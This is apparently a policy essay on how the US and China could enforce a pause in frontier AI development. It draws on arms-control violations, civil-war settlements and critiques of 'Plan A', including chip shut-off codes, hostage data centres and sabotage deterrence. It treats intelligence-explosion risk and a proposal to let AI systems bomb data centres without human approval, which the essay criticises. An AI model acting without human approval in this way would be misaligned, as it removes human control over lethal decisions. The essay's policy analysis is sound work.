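Whether a response comes in time also depends on what the cheat achieves by catching up. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower breaks out at the start and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. The follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, at month 39.6. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do lasting damage.

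The credibility of the threat to restart depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. Gan's underlying scenario puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent if a race begins at the start of the pause, compared with 40 per cent in the game. At 80 per cent, the leader would rather wait than restart even after discovering a breakout, so monitoring can't deter a breakout. A race becomes safe enough for the threat to be credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and rising monitoring costs end the agreement at month 10.4.

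In a safer scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the leader would restart, but the pause is worth much less, so the agreement becomes unsupportable almost immediately. A government that regards racing as close to suicidal should look for a response that doesn't require it to race, such as destroying the violator's compute.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help direct a nationwide defence. These radars took years to build, so restricting them gave each side a long warning of a breakout.

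In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space. When the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, American officials had thought such a violation very unlikely because they were almost certain to detect it. But Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) conclude in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that the likelihood of detection didn't deter the Soviets, who assumed that the American response would be acceptable. Iklé had warned that governments might make this assumption, and that it would sometimes be correct.

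Observers disagreed about how much the Krasnoyarsk radar mattered. Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* lists missile-tracking radars among the most serious Soviet violations. Hafemeister agrees that the radar clearly broke the treaty but considers it militarily insignificant, because it could do little to help shoot down American missiles. His view fits the outcome better. The radar was unfinished, so the United States could press its complaint for six years without losing the ability to respond.

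The United States could also withhold new arms agreements. State Department instructions to American negotiators in Geneva, written after the Washington summit of December 1987, ruled out any agreement on strategic weapons or on defence and space until the dispute over the radar was resolved. Washington demanded that the Soviets dismantle the radar, which they agreed to do in 1989. The two countries signed START in 1991.

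The United States applied this pressure selectively. It had signed the INF Treaty in 1987 despite the radar, and as Egel and Vaynman point out, the ABM Treaty survived the violation. Moscow could therefore gain by correcting one breach without renegotiating everything else.

Koch and colleagues attribute the result mainly to American persistence, helped by there being only two countries involved. They doubt that America's allies, who were sceptical that the violation was serious, would have insisted on dismantlement for so long. But they think the Soviet Union might have held out if Mikhail Gorbachev hadn't come to power. The American refusal to conclude START probably worked because Gorbachev's government wanted the treaty more than the radar.

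### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991, the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 of them. Early disputes were mostly about procedure, such as how the Soviets transported missiles and what they had to report. In early 1990, however, the United States learned that three Eastern European countries had Soviet-made SS-23 missiles that Moscow had never declared. American officials chose not to delay START until the countries destroyed the 72 missiles.

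The later violation was more serious. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The treaty's inspections had ended more than a decade earlier. Koch and colleagues note that when the two sides signed, ten years of verification after the missiles were destroyed had seemed adequate. Russia denied the violation and said the missile's range was below the limit. Outsiders couldn't settle the dispute by looking at the missile, whereas they could see where a giant radar stood and which way it faced.

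The United States tried diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then announced its withdrawal from the INF Treaty in February 2019 and left that August. It tested a ground-launched cruise missile about two weeks later. The withdrawal restored America's right to build such missiles, but Russia kept the 9M729 and no longer had a treaty obligation to give it up.

Washington could detect and lawfully respond to both violations, but it had much less leverage in the second case. In the 1980s it could withhold new agreements that Moscow wanted. In the 2010s its main remaining threat was to end a treaty that Russia seems to have valued little. President Putin had complained in 2007 that the treaty denied Russia missiles that other countries were acquiring. Ending the treaty was therefore the kind of restorative measure that Iklé thought a violator might accept.

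The comparison is weakened because relations between the two governments were improving when Gorbachev gave up the radar but deteriorating when Russia kept its missile. Ford (2020) argues in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* that Moscow's violations have closely tracked the wider security environment. Better leverage might not have saved the INF Treaty, but it would have given Russia a reason to consider complying.

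Both cases took too long to serve as a timetable for an AI pause. The United States took six years to resolve the Krasnoyarsk dispute and five to go from public accusation to withdrawal over the 9M729, whereas in Gan's example the follower catches up within a year. Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify the likeliest violations before signing and decide as far as possible how they would respond. They expect politicians to be reluctant to admit to such planning, but think a rival must know about it to be deterred. For an AI pause, the plan should specify who can order a restart, what evidence they need and which data centres they would use. The government should rehearse it often enough to know how many weeks it takes.

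## Exchanging concessions in stages and relying on guarantors

A government that can restart development within weeks can enforce a pause by itself. If an agreement takes that ability away, the government needs another protection against cheating. Negotiators usually offer a schedule for both sides to make concessions in small steps, a guarantor, or both.

### Small reciprocal steps

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling imagines two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Once one has paid, the other would do better to keep its money, so neither wants to pay first. If each instead splits its million into 100 payments of $10,000 and they take turns, neither can lose more than $10,000 to a cheat, and whoever skips a payment ends an exchange that both wanted to finish.

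A schedule like this also gives the injured side a response it will be willing to use, because it can withhold its next step. Schelling similarly argues that few recipients of foreign aid will believe a threat to end all aid over a small misuse of funds, but they may believe a threat to cut it slightly each time. In the inequality *s × w × L > G*, smaller steps reduce what a cheat gains from one violation (*G*) and make the injured side more willing to respond (*w*).

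Schelling also recommends striking minor bargains first, for practice, so that each side can show that it understands the value of being trusted. He advises rivals who hope for a large settlement to keep some minor issues open for this purpose.

Staged payments are weakest when the parties know which payment is last. No later payment depends on it, so whoever owes it can safely keep the money. A party that expects this has less reason to make the payment before it, and in strict theory the same reasoning can extend back to the first payment, so that the exchange never starts. With $10,000 at stake, most parties would accept the risk, and they can reduce it by starting another exchange before the first one finishes.

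### When the last step decides everything

Arms reductions are harder to exchange than donations because steps of the same size can carry different risks. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 missiles and scrap 100 in each round, with A always going first. B can cheat by stopping once A has scrapped its 100 for that round.

| Round in which B stops | A's missiles | B's missiles | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
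| 1 | 900 | 1,000 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 500 | 600 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 8 | 200 | 300 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 9 | 100 | 200 | 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | A has none |

B should therefore cooperate for nine rounds and cheat in the tenth. If the two sides took turns going first, they would share the risk, but the last round would be just as dangerous. If each instead scrapped 10 per cent of what it had left, B's lead could never exceed 1.1 to 1. But they would need 22 rounds to get below 100 missiles each, and would never reach zero. Staging works much better for an agreement that leaves both sides with something.

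In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, the political scientist Barbara Walter (1997) finds the same difficulty in civil wars. A government and its rebels can disarm gradually and reciprocally, but to become one country they eventually have to give up their separate armies. Once their forces fall below some threshold, neither can defend itself alone, and each knows that the other need only wait until then to take advantage. Walter adds that a plan that is 95 per cent safe may look good in theory but still be unacceptable to people who would die if it failed.

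An AI pause could have a threshold too. If 100,000 chips are enough to catch up with a violator in time, a country with two million loses little enforcement capacity by handing over the first 1.9 million and nearly all of it by handing over the rest. A negotiator should find that threshold before agreeing to a schedule, and make sure no single step weakens a party more than is safe.

Some concessions can't be divided. Schelling gives the example of two neighbours who each value a scout troop at eight hours of their time a week, when one of them would have to spend ten hours a week running it. Together they would gain, but neither will volunteer unless the other can compensate him. Schelling suggests linking such a task to a second one, so that each party does one of them. Two governments could pair indivisible concessions in the same way and carry them out simultaneously. The concessions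 would still need to be roughly equal in value, and neither should be easier to reverse than the other.

### Walter's study of civil wars

Walter asked why warring states usually reach a settlement while governments and rebels usually fight to the end. Between 1940 and 1990, negotiators settled 55 per cent of wars between states but only 20 per cent of civil wars. She examined 41 civil wars, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. She counted a settlement as successful if the combatants had bargained over it and if it left the opposition intact and ended the war for at least five years.

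All six wars in which an outside power guaranteed the combatants' safety ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the other 35. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because 24 of those 35 wars never had serious negotiations. The table shows only the 17 wars, out of all 41, that did.

| Outside guarantee | Wars with negotiations | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|
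| None | 11 | 2 |
| Weak (a public promise to intervene) | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate (at least 500 soldiers) | 3 | 3 |
| Strong (at least 10,000 soldiers) | 2 | 2 |

If guarantees made no difference, the chance of all six guaranteed wars being among the eight successes would be about 1 in 440. The two successes without guarantees, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit Walter's explanation because the parties had no organised armies of their own to disband, so they were never left defenceless.

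Outside powers might guarantee only settlements that would have held anyway, so Walter checked what happened when the parties had settled their political disputes but lacked a guarantee. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides agreed on a joint army and shared posts. Britain and Canada then declined to join a peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the terms. This is good evidence that combatants cared about protection, though it doesn't prove that peacekeepers would have saved the agreement.

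Some of Walter's coding also makes guarantees look more effective than they were. Chad's factions were promised a neutral African force in 1979, but it did not arrive on schedule. Walter records no guarantee that failed, so she must have counted Chad as having none, although her definition of a weak guarantee requires only a public promise. A party that is about to disarm can't wait to see whether the promised troops arrive before deciding whether it has a guarantee. Walter also counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, but historians usually date that civil war from 1975 to 1990.

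According to Walter, a credible guarantor needs its own interest in upholding the agreement, enough force to punish whichever side breaks it, and a way to show resolve, such as troops already in place. The guarantor doesn't have to be neutral. In the 1979 settlement that created Zimbabwe, Britain's perceived bias towards white Rhodesians seems to have reassured them. The black opposition signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops.

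Walter's most useful finding for arms control is that a party can accept a weaker guarantee if it keeps more of its own strength. In Sudan in 1972, the rebels' guarantee was little more than the Ethiopian emperor's personal promise, but the settlement gave them a regional government and half the posts in the army's southern command. In Lebanon in 1958, the political terms were limited, but the United States had 14,000 soldiers in the country. Walter also found that demands to disarm often made former enemies more afraid, and that they were more likely to carry out an agreement if each could keep weapons that the other could see.

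Later research mostly supports a role for outsiders but gives more weight to the terms of the settlement. Walter, in *Committing to Peace*, extends the data to 1992 and again finds that combatants rarely settle without active outside intervention. *Mediated War and Civil War* cites Fortna's work associating peacekeeping with longer peace, and Hartzell and Hoddie's work suggesting that power-sharing helps when the parties carry it out. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* examines whether guarantees have to be forceful. One reason for doubt is Nicaragua, which Walter counts among six successes, where the guarantee consisted of 800 Venezuelan paratroopers and 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers. The rebels were also promised zones covering a fifth of the country, which they could police themselves.

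### Angola, 1991 to 1992

In May 1991, after 16 years of civil war, Angola's governing party, the MPLA, and the UNITA rebels signed the Bicesse accords. Both sides were to gather their soldiers in camps, collect their weapons, and form a single army before elections in late 1992. The United Nations sent 350 unarmed military observers. According to UN Peacekeeping, their main task was to verify that joint teams from the two sides were monitoring the ceasefire. Africa Portal's *Background To The Angola Crisis* (2023) says the UN force in Namibia in 1989 had been ten times as large.

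Disarmament fell behind schedule and became lopsided. The Peace Accords Matrix, a database of peace agreements, shows that by early September 1992 the government had demobilised 54,737 soldiers and UNITA only 7,257. Most of UNITA's other troops were together in the camps where the collected weapons were stored. Both sides were also cheating. The Government of Canada's *United Nations Angola Verification Mission II* describes them handing in old or broken weapons and hiding newer ones. The Angolan government was also building up a paramilitary police force.

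The two armies formally dissolved two days before the vote, when the new joint army barely existed. The election decided who would govern in a single step. Conciliation Resources' *Why did Bicesse and Lusaka fail* explains that the accords didn't provide for a coalition, so the loser would be left with little except whatever force it had kept. The MPLA won 54 per cent of the parliamentary vote to UNITA's 34. UNITA alleged fraud and its generals left the joint army, although the UN judged the election generally free and fair.

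UNITA then began seizing towns, and by late November it controlled 57 of the country's 164 municipalities. In Luanda, where the government was stronger, three days of fighting reportedly killed thousands, most of them connected to UNITA. Each side suffered most where it was less able to defend itself. The Independent reported that UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, later called his supposedly disbanded guerrillas back to their units, telling them he had uniforms, arms and ammunition ready.

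Walter's theory explains why neither side disarmed honestly, but fear may not have been the only cause. Conciliation Resources suggests that UNITA's leaders refused to consider the possibility of defeat. If so, reassurance would have achieved little, and the agreement needed a guarantor that could deter them. The observers could neither reassure nor deter. The United States had a strong interest in Angola, but it expected UNITA to win and cared more about that result than about the process. A guarantor that cares mainly about who wins may lose interest in the agreement when its favourite loses.

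In the 1994 Lusaka agreement, the negotiators tried to correct these faults. ReliefWeb describes more flexible deadlines, power-sharing, and a UN mission with enough force and funding to do its job. Angola still returned to full-scale war in December 1998. The UN had sent thousands of troops, well above Walter's threshold for a moderate guarantee, so Lusaka would have been the first exception to her findings if it had fallen within the period she studied. She had warned that multilateral guarantees are less credible because any member's hesitation weakens them.

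A simpler change, postponing Angola's 1992 elections until the conditions for them were met, might have helped. The UN treated the date as fixed, though it later postponed Mozambique's elections when conditions there weren't ready. A staged agreement should make each step depend on completing the previous one, and state what happens if a deadline passes.

### Northern Ireland, 1998 to 2005

In Northern Ireland, the political terms took effect before disarmament. The parties signed the Good Friday Agreement in 1998 and formed a power-sharing government in December 1999, while the Irish Republican Army (IRA) still had its weapons. The agreement aimed for disarmament by May 2000. Britain suspended the new government in February 2000 because the IRA hadn't started disarming, and restored it a few months later. Britain could apply and lift this punishment without ending the peace.

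The British and Irish governments gave the task to a commission of three foreigners, which the UK government describes as entirely independent of government. CAIN's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005) contains the commission's account of its work. The commission began meeting the IRA's representative in 1999 and witnessed a first act of disarmament in 2001, a third in 2003, and a much larger final series in September 2005. The commissioners examined the weapons and compared the totals with estimates from the security forces.

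The IRA refused to allow photographs or anything else that resembled surrender. The commission agreed to withhold its inventory until all the paramilitary groups had finished, partly because no group wanted to be seen disarming faster than the others. Its chairman, John de Chastelain, believed the IRA had handed over everything but admitted that he couldn't be certain. In the *Joint Statement by Bertie Ahern and Tony Blair* (2005), the Irish and British prime ministers accepted the commission's finding. Many unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, remained sceptical.

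This wasn't an even exchange of arms, because the main loyalist groups on the opposing side were still armed in 2005. CAIN lists reports from 2009 and 2010 on their disarmament. The IRA could go first because its political allies no longer depended on its weapons for influence. It also gave up less than the quantity of weapons suggests because, as de Chastelain pointed out, anyone could still make a bomb from fertiliser and sugar. The British state had always been far stronger, so disarmament didn't change who would win a war. The case is therefore weak evidence that equal rivals can disarm without a guarantor.

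It does show the value of delivering the reward first. By 2005 republicans had spent years pursuing their aims through politics, whereas UNITA was supposed to dissolve its army before an election that would decide whether it had any power. A government asked to give up a means of punishment should similarly try to have the other side's concessions operating, and hard to withdraw, before it completes its own.

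### Guarantees and assurances

Diplomats use similar words for different promises. A guarantee commits a third party to respond to a violation, for instance by sending troops or cutting off supplies. An assurance may commit it only to consult the others, as with the Budapest Memorandum that Ukraine received in 1994. Academics also use "guarantee" loosely. Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, notes that the literature on third-party guarantees covers verification and operational support as well as enforcement.

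The difference can decide whether a violation pays. In the earlier example of a party that had given up half its means of response, a cheat stood to gain 10 and expected to lose only 8. Now add a guarantor that could inflict another 20. If the chance of detection is still 0.8 and *g* is the chance that the guarantor then acts, the violation stops paying when

*8 + 0.8 × g × 20 > 10*

The guarantor deters cheating if there is more than a 12.5 per cent chance that it will act, but that chance has to exceed 62.5 per cent if the injured side has given up everything. A guarantor that might not act can therefore add to a party's own strength but is a poor substitute for it. A promise to consult adds to deterrence only if the consultation leads somebody to act, and observers like those in Angola only make cheating more likely to be detected.

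A party should check what event obliges the guarantor to act under the guarantee clause, who decides whether that event has happened, and what the guarantor must do and by when. It should give the promise much less weight if the guarantor's legislature still has to approve the response.

### Who could guarantee a pause between the United States and China

No third country has the force to punish either the United States or China, so none meets Walter's second condition. The UN Security Council can't serve as guarantor either, because both countries can veto its decisions.

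The countries that supply the chip industry come closest to serving as guarantors. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could together promise to cut off whichever side broke the agreement. A cutoff would slow the growth of the violator's computing capacity but leave it with the chips it already had. These suppliers also depend on American military protection, so Washington may doubt that they would ever act against it. They would be more willing to act against China, but export controls already deny China their best products, so they have less left to withhold.

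Other countries could still do narrower jobs, such as certifying that each stage is complete before the next begins, or supplying inspectors, as Canada, Finland and the United States supplied the three commissioners in Northern Ireland. Washington and Beijing could also jointly guarantee the security of smaller states that gave up AI projects, and their greater strength would make the guarantee easier to uphold.

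The best substitute for a guarantor between the two great powers is the strength each keeps for itself. Walter argues that states settle their wars more often than civil war enemies do because they can keep their armies, so a state that is cheated may be no worse off than before it signed. A pause that only halts training leaves both governments in roughly that position. If they instead put all their chips and factories under joint control, they come closer to the position of civil war enemies who merge their armies, and each has to fear that the other will take control of the joint body.

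Schelling suggests that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use, but can't trust each other's promises, may have to destroy its usefulness to both. Governments could similarly rebuild data centres so that the centres can serve customers but can't train large models without months of work. Each side would then rely less on the other's word, but they should compare how long each would take to convert its data centres back. If one needs six months and the other needs two, the faster side gets a four-month head start when the agreement collapses.

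## Keeping a means of punishment inside an AI agreement

No outsider could punish the United States or China for breaking a pause, so each would have to rely on its own ability to punish the other. Negotiators can write that ability into the agreement. The oldest method is an exchange of hostages, in which each party leaves something it values where the other can harm it. Schelling saw the nuclear balance as a modern version, with whole populations as the hostages.

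A hostage works best if losing it would hurt the owner but keeping it wouldn't benefit the holder. Suppose A leaves chips worth 20 to it on B's territory. If B could gain 15 by using the chips, it has a reason to seize them even when A has kept every promise. If the chips stop working as soon as anyone seizes them, B can still punish A by taking them but can't profit from it.

Parties can also keep the ability to rebuild what they gave up. In a 1962 Foreign Affairs article on total disarmament, Schelling argued that disarmed countries would still have the factories and skills to make weapons, so peace would depend on how a race to rearm was likely to go. If a short head start would decide the race, each side would be tempted to rearm first.

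An AI pause that only halts training leaves both governments able to restart. But the threat to restart is less useful if the pause has made a race more dangerous, which could happen under Plan A because it would let both countries keep building chips.

### Why compute built during a slowdown makes a collapse worse

Plan A would slow software progress from about 2030 while the world's stock of compute kept growing. The extra chips are meant to support economic growth and to run AI designs that are safer but less efficient. The plan's main aim is to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves much faster than people could. If the deal collapsed, the extra chips would speed up that explosion. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the plan, compares the chips to firewood stacked inside a city that is trying to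 keep out a fire.

Kokotajlo describes the same danger in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A country that was a year away from superintelligence when it signed in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033.

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute has grown by a factor of *c*, then

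*speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ c)*

The table applies this to the growth rates that Forethought takes from the plan, which are about fivefold a year until the start of 2034 and about 1.6-fold a year after that. The last column uses a Plan A author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or significantly degrading within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the annual risk is about 7 per cent.

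| Start of year | Compute compared with 2030 | How long an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take | Chance that the deal has already failed or degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5 times | 118 days | 7% |
| 2032 | 25 times | 38 days | 13% |
| 2033 | 130 times | 12 days | 19% |
| 2034 | 630 times | 4 days | 24% |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 50% |

Nobody has tested the five-for-ten rule over a range nearly this wide, and some experiments may take days no matter how many chips a developer has. But even a much weaker effect would leave the injured side far less time to respond in 2034 than in 2030.

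Forethought also warns that more companies and countries would have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, and that companies would be publishing new algorithms. The governments would ban some of these as too dangerous to use, but a cheat could adopt all the banned ones at once. A government that suspected its rival of preparing to do this would be tempted to do it first, as in Schelling's race to rearm.

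How much the extra compute matters depends on how dangerous an unrestrained intelligence explosion would be without a deal. If it would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster adds little risk. But if the risk was 10 per cent to begin with, the extra compute could make a collapsed deal much worse than no deal at all.

The author who cites the 50 per cent risk of breakdown also puts the risk from a covert project at about 20 per cent, and thinks a breakdown would usually be slightly less harmful than being overtaken. Breakdown is still the larger concern because it is much more likely. If the two risks were independent, Plan A would have about a 40 per cent chance of avoiding both (0.5 × 0.8). They probably aren't, since discovering a covert project could end the deal. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent, which implies he expects the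 world to survive many of these failures. These are all personal judgments, and no AI agreement yet exists to test them against.

### How mutually assured compute destruction would work

To make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous, Plan A would let each country destroy the compute the other had built since signing, or force the other to destroy it. Kokotajlo proposes two mechanisms for this.

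One proposal is to build shut-off devices into new chips. Each new American chip would need regular coded messages from China to keep working, and each new Chinese chip would need them from the United States. Either government could then stop the other's chips by withholding the messages.

The other mechanism relies on geography. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, Chinese forces could move on the Mongolian sites, and the American staff would presumably destroy the chips to keep China from capturing them. The United States could likewise move on the Chinese sites in Canada. Kokotajlo suggests using both mechanisms because some politicians would distrust a technical device that might contain a hidden flaw, while others would refuse to put data centres abroad.

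The sites have to be close to the rival. One of the plan's authors expects that if they were further away, the two countries would be more likely to fight over them, the owner might defend them successfully, or neither side might bother to destroy them. An owner that can't hold a site has a strong reason to destroy it. Data centres at home would be worse still, because China would have to fire missiles at places such as Northern Virginia, which could start a world war.

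Each country would also keep an agreed reserve of chips in storage, safe from destruction. The reserves would reflect the balance before the deal, which Forethought puts at 80 per cent American, 8 per cent Chinese and 12 per cent for everyone else. If the agreement collapsed, each government would in principle return to roughly the outside option it had when it signed. For a negotiator, this is the most valuable part of the design because it limits how much a party's bargaining position can weaken while the agreement lasts.

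The reserves would need inspection too. In Kokotajlo's example, a country with its 2029 stock of chips was a year away from superintelligence. A government that secretly reopened its reserve and used algorithms published since then might need less than a year.

A party that cheated could copy its latest models and algorithms to a safe place before its data centres were destroyed, then rebuild quickly if it still had chip factories and large numbers of robots. Plan A would therefore put the factories and robots within the rival's reach as well, in special economic zones. Forethought calculates that carrying out the threat to destroy them all would then destroy most of the physical economy.

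The response must also be very fast. If an intelligence explosion takes four days and inspectors need three to confirm it, only one day is left to respond. The cheating country may have already disabled the shut-off devices, or be ready to fly in troops to defend its sites. Forethought suggests barring the owner's armed forces from the host country, which would make that defence harder to prepare.

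More AI powers would complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up and put some data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign states that would bargain for themselves. Kokotajlo answers that other countries could take their place, and that many would welcome the influence. He accepts that a host would gain some power over the chips on its territory. The United States and China would therefore have to consider what the hosts might demand once the data centres were too expensive to move.

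### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Forethought's main worry is that governments could destroy each other's compute but would choose not to. A nuclear power refrains from attacking because its victim would strike back. Under Plan A, a government that wanted to punish a cheat would likewise expect to lose its own data centres in retaliation, which would discourage it from punishing the violation.

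Let *D* be what a government would lose in a catastrophe, *r* the chance of one if it tolerates the violation, *r′* the chance after both sides have lost their new compute, and *E* the economic loss it would suffer from the destruction. Carrying out the threat makes sense only if

*(r − r′) × D > E*

Suppose *D* is 100, *E* is 20 and *r′* is 15 per cent. If the government thinks the violation carries a 40 per cent risk, destruction saves it 25 and costs it 20, so it acts. If new safety research lowers its estimate to 30 per cent, destruction saves it only 15, so it does nothing. If *E* rises to 50 because the economy depends more on AI, the government acts only if it puts the risk above 65 per cent.

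Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. He imagines an American president who takes office after several years of successful safety research and lets companies proceed to superintelligence, expecting that other governments won't carry out their threats. Those governments have doubts, but they won't wreck their economies over something that will probably be fine.

He replies that governments would still act if they were frightened enough, so anything they tolerated would be less dangerous than an unrestrained race today. They would also have had years to study the risks. This defence is fair if governments judge the risks well, but his own greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. If experts everywhere underestimate the same danger, one government will permit the research and the others will see no reason to stop it.

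Forethought suggests preventing hesitation over enforcement by having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. Even a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year would mean a nearly 10 per cent chance of at least one over a decade. The governments would also be giving AI systems the kind of power that many supporters of a pause want to keep from them.

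Shut-off codes offer a less drastic solution, because a government doesn't have to stop every chip. It could withhold the codes for 2 per cent of the rival's chips for a week. As with Schelling's small cuts in foreign aid, a rival would believe this threat more readily than a threat to end everything. A mistake would also do little damage, since the chips would survive.

However, cheap punishments are easier to misuse. Kokotajlo wants destruction to be expensive so that nobody resorts to it over a tariff dispute. An agreement could reduce the problem by capping the share of chips that either side may switch off in a month and allowing the other side to switch off the same share in return.

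### Disputes short of destruction and threats for other purposes

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of the plan, objects that the plan describes the means of destruction in detail but offers no procedure for settling disputes before using them. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI system acquire new abilities after its release, so safety tests done before release would mean little. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries.

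The essay argues that agreements normally narrow what governments have to fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute rules are supposed to do. It also argues that neither Washington nor Beijing would be likely to put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would handle disagreements, and that the two probably could not accept the same tie-breaker.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. He said the plan would improve on the current situation even without one. Kokotajlo adds that governments could still use ordinary forms of pressure, such as tariffs.

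The parties may be able to avoid choosing a tie-breaker by agreeing on a default. For instance, they could stop using a disputed training method for 90 days while experts from both countries examine it, then resume unless both governments ban it. This gives each government a temporary veto, so the agreement would have to limit how often either can use it. A side that fears dangerous research more than delay would instead want the method to stay banned until both governments allow it.

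The same essay warns that a government could use its power over the other's compute for unrelated purposes. Kokotajlo replies that nobody would believe a threat to destroy both countries' data centres over a trade dispute. This is convincing for minor quarrels but much less so for a war over Taiwan, which he lists among the events that could end the deal. The essay adds that an unstable leader might carry out the threat for no good reason.

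According to Astral Codex Ten, an agreement between the United States and China has to be "trustless", meaning that each side benefits even if it expects the other to cheat whenever it can. Mutually assured compute destruction doesn't meet this standard, because each government has to trust the other not to exploit its control over the chips.

Unequal dependence on AI makes it more tempting to misuse the punishment. Suppose American output is 100 and would fall to 60 if both countries lost their new compute, while Chinese output is 90 and would fall to 72. Both would be poorer, but China would have overtaken the United States. A Chinese leader who cared mostly about relative power might then welcome a pretext for imposing the punishment.

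Forethought's figures suggest that the United States would face the opposite temptation. In 2040 under Plan A, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent. If both lost everything except their reserves, the American advantage would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1. Negotiators could choose different reserves, but each side would still compare them with what it held at the time. Negotiators should therefore estimate both countries' losses at every review, and stop adding chips if one country would clearly come out ahead.

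The essay's last objection is that dangerous AI research is hard to detect. Both sides know that radar can show when a country has launched nuclear missiles. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI research, and the experts who would have to recognise dangerous work often disagree. A government considering the deal might therefore expect its rival to trigger the destruction for a reason other than dangerous research.

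Kokotajlo proposes that research data centres publish logs of their activity in real time, so that rival companies and governments would notice anything alarming almost immediately. The logs would show what a developer was doing, but he admits that companies and governments could still disagree about whether it was dangerous.

An agreement could instead define violations by acts that everyone can see, such as expelling inspectors, cutting off the logs, tampering with a shut-off device or sending troops towards a data centre. These acts are much closer to a missile launch in how visible they are. This definition wouldn't cover dangerous experiments that a company runs openly with its government's approval, so the parties would still need a procedure for those.

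### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence that requires no agreement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such projects relatively easy to sabotage, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

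If they are right, the threat of sabotage already affects what each government could expect without a deal. In the earlier worked example, A could expect 5 from a contest and B could expect 3, so avoiding it left them 2 better off in total. If the prospect of sabotage raised each side's losses from a contest from 1 to 3, A could expect only 3 and B only 1, and avoiding the contest would leave them 6 better off. Both would then accept more settlements, and power could shift further before bargaining broke down.

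Sabotage is a much less dependable way to enforce a pause. Without inspectors, a government has to find the project through its own spies, and it may strike too late or hit the wrong target. The project's owner can disperse its chips or put them underground. A cyberattack may work only once, because the victim will fix the weakness. A strike on another nuclear power's territory could start a war, so a government may hesitate as much as it would over destroying its own data centres.

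An agreement can make sabotage easier because inspectors will learn where the other side keeps its chips, which is another instance of the transparency-security trade-off. If only one country has weapons that can reach the other's data centres, mutual inspection improves that country's position much more than the other's. Plan A is designed to avoid this imbalance by putting each country's new data centres within the other's reach.

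### Enforcement by a coalition

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a coalition would impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt a dangerous project. It could also use visa bans and control exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later.

These measures are needed partly because other countries could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The coalition would have strong leverage over such a country, because the United States and China have most of the world's chips and could cut off access to their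 markets.

It would be much weaker if one of those members cheated, because the council would be divided and the injured member would have to act alone or with its allies. Disrupting the project would then resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe and carry a similar risk of war.

The injured side would have some advantages over a government without a treaty. Inspectors would have had continuous access to the declared chips, so the injured side would know where most of them were. The ban on research into better algorithms would also leave a cheat with fewer new ideas to exploit. But the draft doesn't give either country as much direct control over the other's chips as Plan A's shut-off codes would.

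### Building fewer chips instead

Forethought would prefer to start by banning new data centres and chip factories while allowing software to improve slowly. If the deal collapsed, a race would start with far less compute, both sides would need time to build more, and there would be much less compute to destroy. A commenter on *AI 2040*, the plan's announcement, guesses that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could alone gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

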